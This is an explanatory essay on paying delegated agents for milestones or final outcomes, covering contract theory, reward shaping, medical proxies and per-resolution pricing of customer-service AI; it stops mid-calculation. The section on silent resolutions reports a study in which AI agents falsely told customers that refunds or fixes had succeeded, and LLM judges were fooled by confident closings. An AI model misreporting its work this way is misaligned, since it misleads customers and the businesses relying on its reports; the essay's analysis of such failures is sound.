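# Rewarding delegated agents for milestones or for final outcomes

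## Why delegators pay before the outcome is known

When one party delegates a task to another, economists call the first the *principal* and the second the *agent*, who may be a person, a firm or an AI system. The principal benefits from the agent's effort but usually cannot see how much effort the agent made. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform. If the owner offers a flat fee, the designer earns the same for careless work as for careful work. This problem is called *moral hazard*, and the usual remedy is to pay for something the owner can observe, such as extra visitors or revenue.

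The things a principal can observe often don't quite match what the principal wants. The *outcome* is the final result the principal wants. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the outcome, and a *milestone* (or checkpoint) is a proxy that the principal observes partway through the task. The *trigger* is the observable event that causes a payment.

Building a house involves all of these. The owner is the principal, the builder is the agent, and the outcome is a sound house that will stand for decades. Nobody waits decades to pay. In the Australian state of Victoria, Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Deposits and payments for domestic building* lists the share of the price that falls due as the builder completes each stage: 10 per cent for the base, 15 for the frame, 35 at "lock-up" and 25 at "fixing", when the baths, cupboards and internal doors are in. That leaves 15 per cent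 for the deposit and for completion. (These figures predate a law that, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *New domestic building contract laws passed in Victoria* (2025), was to take effect by 1 December 2026 and lets regulations set the stages afresh.)

Some of these milestones are better payment triggers than others. The frame stage counts only once a building surveyor has approved the frame. An owner who pays 35 per cent at lock-up is paying for a closed shell with a roof, external cladding, floors, and external doors and windows. The doors and windows may be temporary, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Deposits and payments for building work*.

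### What waiting would cost

The simplest reason to pay at milestones is that the outcome comes late. A builder has to buy timber and pay carpenters months before anyone can move in, and a bad foundation may take years to show. Inspection can also cost more at the end. A surveyor can check an open frame in one visit, but once plaster covers it, the same inspection means opening up walls. However, early payment leaves the owner with less money to withhold. An owner who has paid through to the fixing stage has at most 15 per cent of the price left.

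Outcomes are noisy as well. A website's revenue depends on the economy as much as on its design, and a designer whose pay swings with revenue will want compensation for the swings. The principal ends up bearing that cost. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), contains the standard formula for the compromise. If the agent receives a fixed sum plus a share α of the measured result, the best share is

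α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure, and c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. Take r and c″ both equal to 1. A perfect measure then supports a full share, a measure with variance 1 supports a half, and one with variance 4 only a fifth. A milestone that the principal can observe almost without error therefore allows a much sharper incentive than a noisy outcome does. The formula takes for granted, however, that the agent has just one kind of effort to give, so that work towards the measure is always work towards the outcome.

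The same theory gives an exact condition for when a milestone is worth adding to a contract that already pays on the outcome. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that an extra signal can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome already carries. (The early papers print his name without the dots.) Write x for the outcome, y for the extra signal and a for the action. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability density of x and y splits into two factors:

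f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

In that case, once the principal knows x, the distribution of y no longer depends on what the agent did. This is the *informativeness principle*. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, and the machine may fail because of a part he services or a part he has no control over. Recording which part failed improves the contract, because he can then earn more when he could not have prevented the failure. By contrast, if a householder's precautions change the chance of a break-in but not the size of the loss, the size is no evidence about the precautions, and a risk-neutral insurer does best with a flat deductible.

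The result holds even when the signal is noisy, so even casual supervision has some value. But the proof assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and write into the contract, and it does not show how large the gain is. It also relies on a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, which considers only small changes in the agent's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces this with a condition that also covers larger changes.

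The principle supports basing pay on a milestone alongside the outcome, but not on the milestone alone. In some settings, milestones add nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe their earlier model in which the agent works continuously, watches the results accumulate and can adjust at any moment. Under that model's assumptions, an efficient contract pays a fixed rate on the final total, regardless of what was observed along the way.

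With a milestone payment, by contrast, the agent receives nothing before reaching the milestone and a lump sum on reaching it. Holmström's lecture describes how this kind of payment affects a salesperson with a monthly target. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. She would have no reason to delay sales if she earned a fixed rate on each one.

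### Agents that learn from reward

The way AI systems learn gives a further reason to reward their progress early. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour to receive more. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard notation of s for the state the program observes, a for its action, r for the reward and π for the *policy*, which is the rule for choosing actions. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action.

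One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an *episode*. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return measured from the first step. The simplest training methods run many episodes and adjust the network to make the actions in high-return episodes more likely.

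An episode may contain hundreds of actions, and a single reward at the end does not show which of them mattered. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. A simple algorithm raises the probability of every action in a successful episode and relies on averaging over many episodes to separate the useful actions from the useless ones. A reward that comes soon after a useful action reduces the number of episodes needed.

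The harder case is a task at which almost every attempt fails. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and receives an *outcome reward*, meaning a reward only for the final result. About nine times in ten, a batch of 1,000 attempts will contain no success. Every attempt in the batch then scores zero, including near misses, and the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy. But if the policy reaches some halfway point once in 100 attempts, the same batch will contain about ten attempts that got that far, and a reward at the halfway point gives the algorithm something to reinforce. Adding such rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. Rewards for the individual steps of an attempt are called *process rewards*.

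Payments and training rewards influence behaviour differently. A *payment* works because the agent anticipates it. The builder sees in the schedule that 35 per cent is due at lock-up and orders the windows before any money moves. A *reward* is a number that the training algorithm uses, after the act, to make the behaviour that earned it more likely. The policy need not represent the reward, and it can keep behaving the same way without one after training stops. A human agent can therefore find a loophole by reading the contract, but training can reinforce a loophole only after the policy has happened to exploit it. Unlike the designer, a learned policy does not need compensation for risk, though noise in the reward slows training.

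Still, much of the economics applies to trained agents. Training moves a policy towards whatever raises its expected return, much as a self-interested agent pursues whatever raises its expected pay. If the easiest way to trigger the reward or payment doesn't achieve the intended outcome, both will tend to take it. Dütting and colleagues suggest that programmed agents may fit the theory's assumption of rational choice better than people do.

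### When the measure covers only part of the job

Most work has several aspects, and a principal can rarely measure all of them. This is the *multitask problem*, which Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced through a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. Standard models with a single kind of effort could represent only the supporters' argument.

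Suppose instead that two activities compete for the agent's limited attention and the principal can measure only one of them. A bonus on the measured activity discourages attention to the other, because the agent gives up bonus money to provide it. In the extreme case, where attention moves freely between the two, the agent will divide it only if both pay the same at the margin. The unmeasured activity pays nothing, so the measured one must also pay nothing, and the best contract is a fixed wage even if the available measure is perfectly accurate.

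This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the principal asks. If they would not, the principal would get nothing for the fixed wage. A neural network trained from scratch has no such willingness, so its developers cannot solve the problem by setting the reward to zero.

Home renovation fits the theory fairly well. Delays are common and miserable for the household, yet Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. A homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder's attention away from these. They concede another plausible explanation, that homeowners change the design so often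 that any deadline would lapse.

### Baker's distortion formula

The economist George Baker worked out how much is lost by using a misdirected performance measure. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), he characterises performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a version that leaves out risk, so it can be worked by hand.

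Let a = (a₁, a₂) be the agent's effort on two activities. The value to the principal is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the values of one unit of effort on each activity. The measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the amounts by which one unit of effort on each activity changes the measure. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The contract pays a fixed salary plus a bonus b for each unit of the measure.

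The agent chooses a to maximise b(g·a) − |a|²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = bg

Effort therefore points in the direction of g whatever the size of the bonus. A larger b only pushes the agent further along the same line. The total surplus is the value produced minus the cost of effort; the pay itself drops out, because it only moves money from one party to the other. Substituting a = bg gives

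S(b) = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

which is largest at

b* = f·g / |g|²

Putting b* back in, and writing f·g as |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g, gives

S(b*) = |f|²cos²θ / 2

If the principal could direct effort perfectly, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. The best possible bonus based on the measure achieves a fraction cos²θ of that surplus. This fraction depends only on the angle θ, because the bonus rate adjusts to offset any rescaling of the measure.

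Suppose the delegator values two activities at f = (3, 1), but the performance measure weights them at g = (1, 3). For a builder, the first activity might be sound work inside the walls and the second the visible progress that completes a stage. Since f·g = 6 and |g|² = 10, the best bonus rate is f·g/|g|² = 0.6.

| Bonus rate | Effort (a₁, a₂) | Measured performance | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
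|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.9) | 3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 1.8) | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | (1, 3) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.2 | (1.2, 3.6) | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Effort directed perfectly | (3, 1) | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The best contract, with a bonus of 0.6, yields a surplus of 1.8, compared with 5 under perfect direction. A higher bonus increases both measured performance and value, but it increases the cost of effort more, and at 1.2 the surplus is zero. Measured performance is 6 both for the agent on the best bonus and for the perfectly directed agent, so a principal who looked only at the measure could not tell them apart, even though the second produces nearly three times the value.

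A measure's past correlation with the final outcome is a poor guide to whether rewarding it will work. Gibbons points out that a division's accounting earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus based on earnings still leads managers to neglect long-term work. The actions a measure encourages once pay depends on it matter more than the correlation. The popular version of this point is Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

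### Three failures

In practice, milestone schemes go wrong in a few distinct ways that need different remedies, although in Baker's model the gaps between measure and value differ only in degree.

*Repeated collection* is a failure in which the agent repeatedly earns the same milestone reward instead of moving on. It can happen only if the reward can be triggered more than once and the agent can return to the state before the trigger. Victoria's builders cannot do this, because the frame payment falls due only once. A contract that paid for every frame inspection passed would reward a builder for taking the frame down and putting it up again.

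In *substitute satisfaction*, the agent meets the trigger in a way that does not serve the outcome. For example, a builder might hang temporary doors purely to bring the lock-up payment forward. Holmström describes a much larger case in his lecture. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers, and as the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank received about $2.6 million from the empty accounts but paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned. In machine learning, *reward hacking* is the general term for scoring highly on a reward while failing its purpose, and it covers both repeated collection and substitute satisfaction.

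An *insufficient milestone* is one that the agent meets honestly but that does not bring about the outcome. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a medical example. Some survivors of a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles and are a risk factor for sudden death, so suppressing these beats with drugs looked like a step towards keeping the patients alive. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first used heart recordings to look for a drug that suppressed the extra beats in each of 2,309 patients. They found one for 1,727 patients, or 75 per cent. Only these patients, who had all reached the milestone, were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo.

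Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Nobody in CAST had gamed the measure. The suppression was real, so more careful checking of the heart recordings would not have protected the patients. The harm came to light because the investigators also counted deaths and compared them with those in a placebo group. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, offer a likely mechanism: flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart, which may help dangerous rhythms start in muscle that is still short of blood. They accept the trial's result for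 patients like those in it, but argue that doctors have since applied it too widely, to people with quite different heart conditions.

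## Customer-service AI billed per resolved conversation

Companies that sell AI for customer service face a version of the problem in CAST, because the sign of success that is easy to record is not the result anyone wants. The result is harder to measure here than in CAST, where the heart doctors could count deaths. Often only the customer knows whether their problem was solved, and many customers leave without saying.

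Intercom, a software company in San Francisco, sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers customers' questions and can also cancel a payment or issue a refund. The business that buys Fin is the principal, and the outcome it wants is a solved problem. The agent is in effect Intercom and Fin together, since Intercom collects the money and designs how Fin behaves. ("Customer" here always means the person with the problem, not the business that pays.)

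Vendors used to charge for customer-service software by the seat, with a fee for each employee who used it. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, explains that this would not work for the company's AI agent, Fin, because a business with 1,000 customer-service staff might need only 200 once Fin took over most of the questions. The better Fin performed, the less Intercom would earn from seats. Intercom also considered charging for every conversation, but in early 2023 buyers were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. It settled on 99 cents for each problem that Fin resolved.

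### When Intercom charges for Fin

The bill then depends on what counts as resolved. According to Fin's pricing page, a customer can confirm a resolution by replying to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". Intercom also counts an *assumed resolution* when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence is enough. Both are triggers for billing, though Intercom calls them "outcomes". Silence is a rather weak proxy for a solved problem, because neither a customer who got what they needed nor one who has given up has a reason to write again.

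Intercom openly states in its list of common questions that the business pays the $0.99 when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human, there is no charge. Intercom advises businesses to set up escalation rules that make Fin hand over sooner. Without a handover, the frustrated customer is a clear case of substitute satisfaction, because the payment trigger fires even though the problem remains.

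Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even if the billing period has ended. As written, the rule does not cover a customer who phones or starts a new conversation instead, and a new conversation could lead to a second charge for the same problem.

Intercom also charges nothing if Fin has only returned a greeting, or if the customer asks for a human. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, on Intercom's help site, describes an exception for customers who ask for a human. Some businesses have Fin collect details before it hands the customer over, and if the customer stops replying while Fin is collecting those details, Intercom still charges.

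Finally, Intercom does not charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied. This rule gives Intercom a small reason to prefer that Fin guess rather than ask. Suppose a customer writes that an order is wrong, and Fin cannot tell whether the item is damaged or missing. If Fin guesses and the customer never replies, Intercom earns $0.99, whereas it would earn nothing if Fin had asked. There is no public evidence that Intercom has tuned Fin to guess.

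### Is a handoff an outcome?

On 12 March 2026 Intercom expanded what it charges for. Its chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, explained why in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). By then Fin was resolving 67 per cent of conversations on average, and businesses were giving it longer tasks, such as handling disputed transactions and changing subscriptions. Many businesses wanted a human to make the final decision. Fin might gather the facts, look up the records and update another system before passing the case on, but under the old rule Intercom earned nothing for that work.

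Intercom now charges $0.99 for a *Procedure handoff*. A Procedure is a set of instructions that the business writes for Fin, and the charge applies when Fin carries one out successfully and the Procedure ends in a planned handoff. Intercom still charges nothing when Fin hands over because it is stuck, or when a technical or logical error stops the Procedure.

For a customer disputing a transaction, a handoff is clearly a milestone, because the money has not come back yet. It can also be insufficient, since Fin may collect every detail correctly and the case may then sit in a queue for a week. "Milestone" seems the better word even though the business, which wrote the Procedure and got what it asked for, might consider the handoff a final outcome. The business asked for the handoff only because it wants disputes settled.

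A handoff can still be worth paying for. In one respect it is easier to check than an assumed resolution, because the employee who receives the case can see straight away whether Fin gathered the right details, whereas nobody can see what a silent customer thinks. Craig Durr, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, says that an AI that turns a fifteen-minute job into a two-minute one has done real work, and he thinks the industry has not settled how to price it. Intercom saw this gap too, and it charges the same $0.99 for a handoff as for a complete resolution, however much work is left for the human.

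### What a $594 bill buys

Suppose Intercom bills a business for 600 resolutions, of which customers confirmed 200 and Intercom assumed the other 400 because the customers didn't reply. At $0.99 each, the bill is $594. (Fin's base plan, which costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, would make the total 50 cents lower.) If a quarter of the silent customers gave up, 100 problems remain unsolved, and the business has paid about $1.19 for each of the 500 that were solved.

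More generally, if a share g of the silent customers gave up, the cost per solved problem is

594 / (600 − 400g)

| Silent customers who gave up | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | $0.99 |
| 10% | 560 | $1.06 |
| 25% | 500 | $1.19 |
| 50% | 400 | $1.49 |
| All | 200 | $2.97 |

The incentive matters more than the extra 20 cents per problem, which may not trouble a business that would otherwise pay a person to answer. Suppose Intercom improves Fin's answers so that 50 of the 100 people who gave up get the help they wanted. The business gains 50 solved problems, but Intercom earns nothing extra because it was already charging for those conversations. If Fin instead becomes slower to offer a human, and 50 people who would have asked for one give up, the bill rises by $49.50 and the number of solved problems stays at 500.

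The rule rewards Intercom for solving problems that would otherwise have gone to a human, and most of the effort probably goes into this. But it pays the same for anything else that stops people from asking for help.

The example also counts all 200 confirmations as real resolutions, which is generous. A customer who writes "Ok thanks" may just be polite, or may mistakenly believe the problem is solved because Fin said a refund was on its way when it wasn't.

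### Zendesk's check and HubSpot's discount

Zendesk charges more than its competitor Intercom and adds a check on whether the AI dealt with the request satisfactorily. Marshall's *Understanding outcome-based pricing* gives Zendesk's price as $1.50 per automated resolution, and TechTarget reports $2.00 for businesses that don't commit in advance. Zendesk usually waits for 72 hours without a reply, and it also has a language model read the conversation to make this check. Zendesk doesn't charge for a conversation that fails, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*.

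Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (May 2026) distinguishes two kinds of resolution. A *contained resolution* is a request that the AI handled with no human involvement or follow-up. A *verified resolution* also needs signals that the result was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, but its "automated resolution rate" now counts both kinds. The rate previously counted only verified resolutions, so it can now rise even if the AI resolves no more requests than before. Businesses have to check the verified figure separately to see what they are paying for.

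A customer's silence can still lead to a charge, because the customer need not confirm anything if the model classifies the conversation as resolved. Zendesk's earlier rule, from 2024, required its AI to confirm only that the response was relevant, which is a much weaker test than whether it solved the problem. One business complained on Zendesk's forum that the system was tagging tickets as resolved when the customer had never said so. In Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a staff member replied that people who get what they need don't always click the button to confirm it. For these automatic replies, the rule therefore counted a ticket as resolved if the customer opened a suggested article and then stayed quiet for 72 hours. The staff member added that more than 90 per cent of tickets are resolved within that time. That figure supports choosing 72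 hours over a longer wait, but it doesn't show that the customers who stayed quiet had been helped.

On 14 April 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, changed the price of its customer-service AI from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. HubSpot says the AI resolves 65 per cent of conversations, so businesses had been paying about $1.54 per resolution.

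| | Fin | Zendesk | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | $1.50, or $2.00 without a commitment | $0.50 |
| Usual period of silence | 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What else the rule requires | Fin gave an answer | A language model judges the request resolved | The AI shared a source or performed an action |

HubSpot charges less than Intercom but defines a resolution more loosely. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* explains that a conversation is excluded only if the visitor sets off a handoff, either by asking for a human or by triggering a phrase or guideline that the business has configured. If an employee steps in unprompted, the conversation can still count as resolved. HubSpot fixes the status 72 hours after the visitor's last message, and later complaints or requests for a transfer don't change it. If a customer replies to an email thread after the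 72 hours, HubSpot reopens the conversation and charges again if it is resolved again. HubSpot presents this as a charge for separate issues, but the rule as written would also let it charge twice for one problem that came back. Intercom would cancel the first charge in that case.

The prices are therefore hard to compare. In the invented example, if a perfect check meant that Zendesk charged $1.50 only for solved problems, Fin would still be cheaper per solved problem unless just over half of the silent customers had given up. This comparison counts only the vendor's bill and leaves out the customers who went away angry.

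### How often does silence mean success?

Direct evidence on this is hard to find, and the closest studies mainly show why. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who stop waiting for a human agent and leave a text chat without telling anyone. The contact centre then can't tell whether it served the customer or lost them. The paper doesn't give a rate of silent abandonment among customers who have already had an answer from an AI, but their silence is ambiguous in the same way.

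*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 real exchanges in which people asked an AI for advice on buying something. In 49 of them, the person never wrote a relevant follow-up. In the other 18, nobody mentioned completing or abandoning a purchase, although one person rejected some suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. The paper does not treat this as a conversion rate of zero, because the people who didn't follow up may or may not have bought something. A billing rule that counts silence as success assumes an outcome that the paper treats as unknown.

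In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined how often AI agents report success when they have failed, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each simulation ended with a check of the database, so the results didn't depend on what the agent or the customer said. In nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have succeeded. For example, an agent might tell a passenger that a $686 refund had gone to their card when the database held no record of it. Advani's counts imply that agents falsely claimed success in about 600 of the 5,826 airline and retail conversations, or roughly one in ten.

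In the telecom tasks, only 3 per cent of failures took this form. Advani suggests this may be because the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed, but notes that confirming this would require more settings of this kind. If that is right, silence is better evidence of a resolution for some problems than for others. A customer whose phone still has no signal finds out immediately and writes back, but one waiting for a refund may not find out for a week that it hasn't arrived, long after any of these vendors has counted the resolution. If the customer then returns to the same conversation, Fin can still reverse the resolution, whereas HubSpot's status is fixed.

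Advani's results also cast doubt on the use of language models to check resolutions, as some vendors do. Advani tested five models as judges of whether the agent had completed its task, and scored them by how reliably they ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with a full description of what the agent was supposed to do. They tended to rate a conversation as successful when the agent's closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

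Zendesk's checking model was not among the five judges, and some of those, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best models, so Zendesk may do better. But Advani's judges could see the agent's actions and their results as well as the chat, while Zendesk describes a check on the text of the conversation. For something like a refund, checking the payment system would be more reliable.

A business can also estimate its own figure by contacting a random sample of silent customers. In the invented example, if it reached 100 of them and 75 said that Fin had solved their problem, the cost per solved problem would probably be between about $1.11 and $1.27. The range would be less trustworthy if people who had given up were less willing to reply. To keep the cost of checking down, *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) discusses paying for a costly inspection only when a cheap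 signal indicates a need for it.

### The argument over outcome pricing

The vendors' best argument is that the alternatives are worse, because a business that pays per seat or per conversation pays the same however well the AI performs. O'Reilly points out in the Stripe interview that under Intercom's rule, Intercom carries much of the risk and loses revenue when the AI performs poorly. She adds that the whole company now concentrates on raising the resolution rate. Dave Lynch, Intercom's vice-president of engineering, argues that businesses can review the conversations Fin resolved and judge their value. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* also argues in favour of Zendesk's pricing, because paying for verified resolutions brings the vendor's interests closer to the buyer's.

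Charging only for confirmed resolutions would give Intercom a reason to pester customers until they confirmed. Intercom would also earn nothing when Fin helped customers who were satisfied but too busy to confirm. In the invented example, it would need to charge $2.97 for each of the 200 confirmed resolutions to earn the same amount.

Durr accepts that outcome pricing is real but thinks vendors are selling it "ahead of any agreed way to score it". Durr objects that a customer who gave up looks the same as a satisfied one, and that the company choosing the proxy for resolution also sends the invoice. Zendesk's check has the same conflict of interest. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that Zendesk describes its verification as independent, but the verifying model is Zendesk's own. Zendesk gains $1.50 when the model wrongly counts a conversation as resolved and loses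 $1.50 when it wrongly counts one as unresolved.

Zendesk concedes that definitions of resolution vary wildly across the market. Even people close to the business can get them wrong. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, introduces its interview by stating that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, but Intercom's help pages contradict this. Durr advises buyers to get the definition in writing, including how it treats a customer's silence, and to test it on four real cases: one the AI handled fully, one it passed on at once, one it passed on after a diagnosis, and one it completed with a human's approval.

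O'Reilly acknowledges that Intercom relies on "basic rules" to decide whether a resolution succeeded, and expects AI to take over that decision. Some competitors already use AI for this. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a language model's judgement that the conversation is resolved. Whether this is better than treating a customer's silence as a resolution depends on how accurate the model's judgements are. Advani's results suggest that buyers should ask for evidence of that accuracy.

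### One fee for screening and another for hiring

In sales, the same vendors charge for events that come well before the result the business wants. Intercom charges $9.99 for a "qualification", according to Sher. The charge applies when Fin classifies a prospective buyer as meeting the business's criteria and directs them to a sales call, a free trial or a sign-up page, whether or not they buy anything. If Fin classifies the person as not qualified, the charge is only $0.99, so Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin qualifies a borderline prospect. The business writes the criteria, which limits how generously Fin can apply them.

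Amazon's cloud division has suggested paying for both an early step and the final result. *Economics for agentic AI on AWS* (Schabert and Roy, 2026) describes a shift among Amazon's customers from large upfront technology investments to paying per outcome. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report a recruitment example from Amazon's guidance, in which a business could pay an AI service $X for each successful candidate screened and $Y for each successful hire. The screening fee arrives early and depends mostly on the AI's own work. The hiring fee is tied more closely to what the employer wants, but it comes later and also depends on the interviewers and on whether the candidate accepts.

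Much depends on what "successful" screening means. Suppose the AI earns X whenever it sends a candidate to interview, and the employer hires that candidate with probability p. The AI's expected pay for sending the candidate is then

X + pY

which is positive however poor the candidate is. With invented figures of X = $20 and Y = $1,000, a candidate with a 1 per cent chance of getting the job is worth $30 to the AI. If an interview costs the employer $150 and a good hire is worth $10,000 before the fees, the same candidate loses the employer $80 on average. Interviewing starts to pay only when p is above about 1.9 per cent.

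Dropping the screening fee would weaken the AI's incentive to send hopeless candidates but not remove it, because the AI would still earn $10 on average for each one and would pay nothing for the interview. The employer could cap the number of interviews or deduct something for each unsuccessful one.

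## A two-stage contract worked through with numbers

In the recruitment example, the screening fee gave the AI a reason to send hopeless candidates to interview. To set the size of an early fee, the principal also needs to know what effort costs the agent and how much the early sign of progress reveals about that effort. Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, built a model that includes both, and simple cases can be solved by hand.

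The agent in this model acts twice. It first chooses an initial action, such as working hard or doing nothing, which leads with known probabilities to an *intermediate state*, such as passing or failing a review. After seeing the state, the agent chooses a final action, which leads with known probabilities to an outcome. Either action may cost the agent something. The principal sees the state and the outcome but neither action, and gains only from the outcome. The principal cannot fine the agent, so every payment is zero or more. Both sides care only about their average gain, so the model leaves out the agent's dislike of risk.

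Zhang and Fang compare three contracts. Under a *standard contract*, the principal pays based only on the outcome. A *pay-halfway contract* adds a payment for reaching certain intermediate states. Under a *terminate-halfway contract*, the principal pays based only on the outcome but ends the project if it reaches certain states, in which case neither side gets anything.

### What the halfway point reveals

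Whether the new contracts earn the principal more than the standard one depends on what the state reveals. Zhang and Fang examine three cases.

| Structure | What the state reveals beyond the outcome | Paying halfway | Terminating halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: each outcome can follow from only one state | Nothing | No gain | No gain |
| Stochastic first stage: the agent has only one initial action | The project's prospects | No gain | Can gain |
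| Deterministic first stage: each initial action leads to a single state | The prospects and the agent's initial action | Can gain | Can gain |

In a tree, the principal can work out the state from the outcome. It could therefore add any payment for a state to the payments for the outcomes that follow it, with the same effect.

In the stochastic case, a halfway payment can influence only the agent's initial action, because the agent has already been paid by the time it chooses a final action. If only one initial action is available, the principal gains nothing from the payment. This agrees with the informativeness principle.

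Paying the agent at the halfway point can save a great deal when the state does reveal the agent's choice. An engine repair can illustrate an abstract example from one of Zhang and Fang's proofs. The mechanic can use a quick method or a careful one. The quick method works nine times in ten and otherwise ruins the engine. The careful method fixes the engine at no further cost half the time. The other half, it uncovers a fault that costs the mechanic 1 to repair, after which the engine runs.

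If the owner pays only for a running engine, the price has to reach 5 before the mechanic prefers the careful method, because the quick method also gets the engine running nine times in ten. Only the careful method ever uncovers the fault, so the owner can instead pay 1 for a running engine and another 0.8 whenever the fault is found, for an average of 1.4. If the quick method worked 99 times in 100, the owner would have to pay 50 under the first contract and an average of 1.49 under the second. The gap grows without limit as the quick method's success rate approaches 100%.

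The owner may still prefer to let the mechanic gamble. With the original figures, the careful method is worth buying only if the owner values a running engine at more than 14 under halfway pay, or more than 50 under outcome pay.

Zhang and Fang give an example in which an employer earns more by terminating a task halfway if it is going badly. A finished task is worth 10 to the employer. Early effort costs the worker 8 and almost guarantees success. A worker who skips it can still attempt a late rescue, which costs 4 and succeeds with probability 0.6. Because of that option, outcome pay high enough to induce early effort would cost the employer too much, so the employer does best to pay 8 for success and accept the late rescue, for a profit of 1.2. If the employer instead ends the task after a bad interim review, the worker can't attempt the rescue. Paying 8.2 for success is then enough to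 induce early effort, and the profit rises to about 1.78.

Paying about 8.08 for a good review and nothing for success would earn the employer 1.91, so this example doesn't show that termination beats paying halfway. Termination has a clearer advantage in the stochastic case. A principal may want to reward careful work even when it reaches a dead end, but some projects reach dead ends however the agent works, and ending those early avoids paying for them. Neither contract is always better. In the engine repair, no rule for stopping the job could match the halfway payment.

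### A teacher, a student and a mid-term

Zhang and Fang's main example is a teacher who sets a student a programming project. A working program is worth 5 to the teacher. Before a mid-term presentation, the student can either work, which costs 1.8 and leads to a pass with probability 0.9, or do nothing and certainly fail. A student who passes will finish the program without further effort. One who fails can either make a late effort, which costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.8, or do nothing and succeed with probability 0.1.

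Suppose first that the teacher pays an amount t for a working program and nothing at the mid-term. After a fail, late effort raises the student's expected pay by 0.7t, so it is worth the cost of 2 only if t is at least 2.86. For any smaller t, a student who works early and is idle afterwards expects

0.9t + 0.1 × 0.1t − 1.8 = 0.91t − 1.8

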